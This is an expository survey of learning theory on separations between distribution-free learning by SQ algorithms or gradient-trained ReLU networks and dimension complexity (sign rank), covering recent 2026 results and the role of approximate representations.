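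In distribution-free learning, one learner, fixed in advance, must reach a small error for every target in a known class and every input distribution. The targets take values 1 and −1, and the error is the probability of a wrong label on a fresh input. *A Separation Between Distribution-Free SQ Learning and Dimension Complexity* (Patel, 2026) proves that a gap remains for SQ algorithms, and *A Distribution-Free Separation Between Learned and Fixed Features* (Barzilai, 2026) proves it for a ReLU network trained with gradients. Both papers compare the learner with fixed features that must represent every target with no errors, and their results depend heavily on that requirement.

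### Dimension complexity and sign rank

The dimension complexity of a class, dc, is the smallest N for which one map φ from inputs to N features satisfies

h(x) = sign⟨w_h, φ(x)⟩ for every function h in the class and every input x.

Only the coefficients w_h may depend on the function. Since the equation holds at every input, the same features work under every distribution, and learning the class reduces to finding a linear classifier in N dimensions.

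A large class can have a small dimension complexity. For example, on the inputs 1, 2, …, M, there are M functions that each equal 1 at a single point i and −1 elsewhere. Linear combinations of the features 1, x and x² can match the sign of every one of these functions, because 1/2 − (x − i)² is positive at x = i and negative at the other inputs. The dimension complexity is therefore at most three, however large M is.

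The functions' values form a matrix with a row for each function, a column for each input, and entries of 1 or −1. The sign rank of this matrix is the smallest rank of any real matrix whose entries have the same signs. It equals the dimension complexity, because a matrix of rank N is a table of inner products between N-dimensional vectors. In *UPPcc is Not Closed Under Intersection*, Bun and Juvekar (2026) describe this geometrically, with each input as a point, each function as a hyperplane through the origin, and every point on the correct side of every hyperplane.

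Lower bounds on sign rank are hard to prove because the real matrix may have entries of any size. The main tool is a 2002 method of Jürgen Forster. If an arrangement in N dimensions exists, one can find another whose unit-length points lie at an average distance of at least 1/N from the hyperplanes. So if every arrangement has a small average distance, N must be large. For parities of d bits, N must be at least 2^(d/2), or about 34 million for d = 50.

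Kamath and colleagues argue that learning requires less than exact representation. Their probabilistic dimension complexity, dc_ε, is the smallest N such that some random map with N features, given the best coefficients, has expected error at most ε for every input distribution and every function in the class. The map's distribution must be fixed in advance, but the coefficients may depend on the sampled map, the input distribution and the target function. *The Power of Random Features and the Limits of Distribution-Free Gradient Descent* (Karchmer and Malach, 2025) relaxes this further with an average version, which draws the target from a given prior and lets the error bound fail for a small share δ of targets.

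These relaxations can reduce the number of features needed from exponential to linear in the dimension. Bun and Juvekar study functions of two d-dimensional integer vectors that are true when the first vector passes one linear test and the second passes another. They prove that this class has dimension complexity 2^(Ω(d)), a result first proved by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Yet 2d + 1 features, the coordinates and a constant, are enough for an error of 1/3 under any distribution. With these features, a linear classifier can apply the first test alone, apply the second test alone, or always output "false". These three predictors make their mistakes on disjoint sets of inputs, so at least one of them has an error of at most 1/3.

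The gap can persist even when the error is much smaller than 1/3. Kamath and colleagues give a class of functions on d bits for which dc_ε is at most of order d⁴/ε, while dc is at least 2^(Ω(d^(1/4))).

### The question from COLT 2026

In *Is the Power of Deep Learning over Linear Models Inherently Distribution Dependent?* (COLT 2026), Feldman, Kamath and Srebro asked whether distribution-free SQ learning implies a low dimension complexity. They also asked whether a linear model can learn everything that gradient descent on a "benign" network learns under every input distribution.

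Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) state the question for networks in *VALG*. Suppose that T steps of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) on a fully connected ReLU network with S parameters reach a fixed expected error below 1/4 for every distribution and every target in the class. They ask whether dc must then be at most C · T · S for a universal constant C, where TS is roughly the training time. Their AI system, also called VALG, proved the inequality only in special cases, such as two-layer networks without biases that learn odd functions, those with h(−x) = −h(x), to an error below 1/(2(d + 1)).

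The word "benign" excludes an easy counterexample. Gaussian elimination can learn parities efficiently under any input distribution, and one can build an artificial network whose gradient steps simulate it. Such a network would learn parities efficiently despite their dimension complexity of 2^(d/2), but we would learn little from it about the networks people train.

### Gradient descent that works on every distribution

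Karchmer and Malach give a reason to expect that networks have no large advantage over random features. They consider mini-batch gradient descent with T steps and S parameters, where each coordinate of the gradient is clipped and rounded to a multiple of c. The batch size must be at least of order log(TS)/c². If this method reaches a squared error of at most 1/5 for every distribution and target, they prove that random features can approximate most of the class. More precisely, for any prior over the targets and any fixed ε and δ, the average probabilistic dimension complexity is at most polynomial in TS/c².

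The rounding is essential because, if c is below 1/(8b), where b is the batch size, the gradients carry enough detail about individual examples for an artificial network to simulate any distribution-free learning algorithm, including Gaussian elimination.

The proof bounds the SQ dimension of the class, which is the largest number D such that, under some input distribution, the class contains D functions with pairwise correlations of at most 1/D. Each coarse gradient coordinate is an approximate average over the data, so the whole training run amounts to an SQ algorithm that makes TS queries with tolerance c/8. A bound by Blum and colleagues then implies that D is at most of order TS/c².

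A class with a small SQ dimension cannot contain many nearly uncorrelated functions, so random members of the class are useful features for one another. A short counting argument shows this for any fixed input distribution. Among any D + 1 functions drawn from the prior, at least one pair must have a correlation above 1/(D + 1), since otherwise the SQ dimension would be larger than D. There are D(D + 1)/2 pairs, so two random functions have such a correlation with probability at least 2/(D(D + 1)). Karchmer and Malach use a longer argument from communication complexity, which gives a correlation and a probability of order D⁻⁸.

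A feature with a small correlation predicts the label only slightly better than chance. Boosting combines many such features into an accurate weighted vote. After each round, it gives more weight to the inputs the current vote misclassifies, then looks for a feature that does better than chance on the reweighted inputs. The final vote is the sign of a linear combination of features, as the theorem requires. It uses on the order of D^24.01 features in total, which is about 10⁷² for D = 1,000.

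The printed proof is missing an argument between the correlation step and the boosting step. The correlation step shows that, for each fixed input distribution, most targets correlate with random features. Boosting and the theorem both require the same targets to correlate with random features under every distribution. The single-point functions show that this requirement can fail. If half of the weight lies on the point i and the rest is spread evenly over the other points, the function for i has almost no correlation with any other member of the class. Every target in the class therefore has a distribution under which random members of the class are useless as features for it. The example does not refute the theorem, because three other features represent the whole class.

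### A class that SQ algorithms learn faster

Karchmer and Malach's theorem, even if correct, would not settle the COLT question, because it covers approximating most targets and the question is about representing all of them exactly. Patel answered the question for SQ algorithms in September 2026, with a class that uses only elementary logic.

Divide the d = m³ input bits into m blocks of m² bits each. A literal is a bit or its negation, and a conjunction is true when all of its literals are true. Each target has one conjunction per block and is true when at least one of them is true. With m = 2 there are two blocks of four bits, and one possible target is

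(x₁ and not x₃) or (x₆ and x₈).

The learner knows the blocks but not the conjunctions.

The lower bound dc ≥ 2^(Ω(m)) comes from a 2010 theorem of Alexander Razborov and Alexander Sherstov. They study the function of two bit strings x and y that is true when every block contains a position where both strings have a 1, and they prove that its matrix has sign rank 2^(Ω(m)). For a fixed y, the negation of this function is true when some block has x equal to 0 at every position where y is 1, which is an "or" of one conjunction per block. Patel's class therefore contains every row of the matrix, up to a change of sign, so its dimension complexity is at least the matrix's sign rank.

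The faster learner relies on a 2025 algorithm by Ilias Diakonikolas, Daniel Kane and Lisheng Ren. When no conjunction fits the labels perfectly, the algorithm finds a predictor almost as good as the best conjunction. On k bits it uses 2^(Õ(k^(1/3))) statistical queries with tolerance 2^(-Õ(k^(1/3))), where Õ hides logarithmic factors. A block has m² bits, so running the algorithm on one block takes 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) queries.

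Patel runs this algorithm on each block separately, using the labels of the whole target. At least one run must beat chance. If one label is much more common than the other, a constant prediction already beats chance. Otherwise the target is true on at least a third of the inputs, so one of the m conjunctions is true with probability at least 1/(3m). That conjunction is never true when the target is false, so it agrees with the target on all the negative inputs and some of the positive ones. This gives an accuracy of at least 1/2 + 1/(5m). Boosting raises the accuracy to 99% using resources polynomial in m.

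Learning thus takes 2^(Õ(m^(2/3))) queries, while an exact linear representation needs 2^(Ω(m)) features. Counting nearly uncorrelated functions, the method behind many lower bounds for squared loss, could not have proved this gap. A class with an efficient SQ learner has a small SQ dimension, so the count exceeds the learner's complexity by at most a polynomial factor. Sign rank gives a larger bound because it requires the representation to classify every input correctly.

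### How one gradient step turns neurons into counters

Patel's algorithm is not a neural network, so the question about gradient descent was still open. In October 2026, Barzilai showed that a two-layer ReLU network can learn the same class with similar resources.

The network receives every bit together with its negation. A block therefore has 2m² literals, of which exactly m² are active on any input. Each block has J neurons, which are connected only to that block. The initial weights are tiny and the initial biases are spread evenly between −2m² and 2m².

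Training has two stages. The first takes a single signSGD step on the hidden layer, using a batch of order (m/ε)⁴ examples. SignSGD moves each parameter with a nonzero gradient by one unit against the gradient's sign and leaves the others unchanged. While computing the gradient, the algorithm adds independent Gaussian noise to each neuron's bias for each example. The second stage freezes the hidden layer and trains the output weights by SGD on fresh examples.

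The noise makes neurons respond to different examples. The neurons the proof uses have such small initial weights that, without noise, nearly all of them would be active on the whole batch or on none of it. With noise, a rare neuron is active on only a few examples. Call this set of examples U, and suppose they all have the label 1 and the neuron's output weight is positive. The gradient then increases the weight of every literal active in at least one member of U and leaves the other weights unchanged.

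Let Z be the set of literals that are inactive throughout U, and let q(x) be the number of literals in Z that are active on a new input x. After the step, the neuron computes

ReLU(b − q(x) + ⟨w⁰, x⟩),

where b is a shifted copy of its initial bias, w⁰ is its tiny initial weight vector, and x now stands for the block's literals. The neuron has become a counter.

In the example with m = 2, take the conjunction "x₁ and not x₃" and let U consist of inputs whose first block is 1000 or 1101. Z then contains only "not x₁" and x₃, the literals inactive in both blocks, so the count q(x) is zero exactly when the conjunction is true. If U contained only inputs whose first block is 1000, Z would also include x₂ and x₄, and the count on 1101 would be 2 even though the conjunction is true there.

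### Choosing the cutoff

A small set U can leave irrelevant literals in Z, so Barzilai's proof allows counts up to a cutoff r rather than requiring a count of zero. It then separates true from false conjunctions in another way.

We can build a suitable U for one block by starting with the empty set and repeatedly adding an example from the batch that satisfies the block's conjunction but has a count above r. Each addition removes at least r + 1 literals from Z, so the process stops after at most 2m²/(r + 1) additions. The literals that would violate the conjunction always stay in Z, because they are inactive in every example that satisfies it. When the process stops, every example in the batch that satisfies the conjunction has a count of at most r, and a union bound shows that nearly all such inputs from the same distribution do too. The result holds for any distribution because the argument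 never uses the distribution's form.

When q(x) ≤ r, the conjunction has at most r violated literals. A polynomial of degree about √r · log(m/ε) can equal 1 at zero violations and be almost 0 from 1 to r violations. The polynomial may be large when there are more than r violations, so the network must multiply it by an indicator that is 1 when q(x) ≤ r and 0 otherwise.

Neurons with different biases supply this indicator. Write ζ for the small number ⟨w⁰, x⟩. Summing over j from 0 to r gives

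Σⱼ [ReLU(j − q + ζ) − ReLU(j − ½ − q + ζ)] = ½ max(r − q, 0) + (ReLU(ζ) if q ≤ r, otherwise 0).

The last term is an ordinary random ReLU feature of the block, except that it is zero when the count exceeds the cutoff. A weighted sum of such features over many random w⁰ can represent the required polynomial. The other term does not depend on w⁰ and cancels if the coefficients average to zero.

The cutoff r affects the width J in two ways. A neuron receives the right noise for a given U with a probability that shrinks exponentially with the size of U, up to a logarithmic factor in the exponent. This requires a width exponential in about m²/r. Fitting the polynomial requires a width exponential in about √r. The two exponents are equal at r = m^(4/3), where both are m^(2/3). With all logarithms included, the total training time is at most

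exp(O(m^(2/3) log²(m/ε))).

The network is so wide that, with high probability, its neurons already include suitable counters for every block after one step, so training does not search for the right sets U. The second stage only has to find the counters' coefficients. This is a convex problem, so standard theory guarantees that SGD solves it.

### The size of the gap

Let R be the training time. Barzilai states the separation as

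dc ≥ R^(Ω((log R)^(1/3))),

and the theorem would allow an exponent of almost √(log R), up to factors of log log R. The number of fixed features therefore grows faster than every power of R, but it is far from exponential in R.

In terms of the input dimension d = m³, training takes exp(Õ(d^(2/9))) steps and the exact representation needs exp(Ω(d^(1/3))) features, neither of which is polynomial in d. To make the learner efficient, Patel scales the class down so that the targets depend on only about (log d)^(9/2) of the d input bits. Learning is then polynomial in d, while the dimension complexity is roughly d^√(log d), ignoring smaller factors. A network for this version must be built to ignore almost all of its inputs.

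The gap appears only at enormous sizes. If all the hidden constants were 1 and ε were 0.1, Barzilai's bound on the training time would fall below 2^m only for m above about 3 × 10⁸, where inputs have more than 10²⁵ bits. The number of training examples is similarly large. An exhaustive search would need only about d/ε examples, because the class contains at most 3^d functions.

Bun and Juvekar report a wider gap for a different learner. An algorithm by Josh Alman, Shyamal Patel and Rocco Servedio learns intersections of two halfspaces in d dimensions in time 2^(Õ(√d)), while the dimension complexity of this class is 2^(Ω(d)). There is no comparable guarantee for neural networks on this class.

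Barzilai considers the COLT question settled, but the training method differs from the one in Zhang and colleagues' statement of the question. The network's wiring follows the known blocks, so it is not fully connected, and it is trained in separate stages using the signs of gradients and injected noise. Barzilai leaves open whether ordinary SGD without added noise can achieve a similar separation.

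The first stage also makes little use of the labels. The proof would still work if every label were set to 1 during that stage, because the required counters depend only on which literals are active in U. The second stage would then fit the true labels using features chosen from unlabelled inputs. The proof requires features adapted to the input distribution, but it does not show that they must depend on the labels.

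### If a few errors are allowed

For Patel's class, the separation disappears if we allow the fixed-feature model a few errors. This follows from a standard construction in circuit complexity, which approximates a conjunction by a random low-degree polynomial.

For one conjunction, draw random subsets S₀, S₁, S₂, … of its literals, where Sₖ includes each literal with probability 2^(−k) and k runs up to about log₂ m². Multiply together the factors

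1 − (number of violated literals in Sₖ).

If no literal is violated, every factor is 1 and so is the product. If some are violated, then with at least constant probability one of the subsets contains exactly one violated literal, which makes the product zero. Multiplying the results of about log(m/ε) independent draws reduces the probability of failure to ε/m.

The sum of these polynomials over all m blocks then equals the number of true conjunctions with probability at least 1 − ε, at any given input. For every input distribution, some draw must therefore give a polynomial that, after subtracting 1/2, has the wrong sign on at most a share ε of the inputs. Its degree within each block is of order log m · log(m/ε). Products of at most that many bits from a single block can thus serve as fixed features for every target and every distribution, and their number is

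exp(O(log² m · log(m/ε))).

For fixed ε, this grows much more slowly than Barzilai's training time, so the separation is compatible with Karchmer and Malach's theorem, which guarantees only approximate representations of most targets. Here a modest number of features approximates every target, although an exact representation takes 2^(Ω(m)) features.

A small number of features does not by itself give a fast learning algorithm. The polynomials can take huge values on the inputs where they fail, so fitting them with squared or logistic loss can work badly, and finding a linear classifier that makes few errors is computationally hard in general. Barzilai's network comes with a training procedure, but the result for random polynomials only proves that good coefficients exist.

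Proving a distribution-free separation from approximate features would be much harder, because a superpolynomial lower bound on dc_ε for an explicit class would solve the circuit problem that already blocks strong lower bounds for classification. If Karchmer and Malach's theorem holds, coarse mini-batch gradient descent could achieve such a separation on only a small share of the targets, whatever the prior over them.
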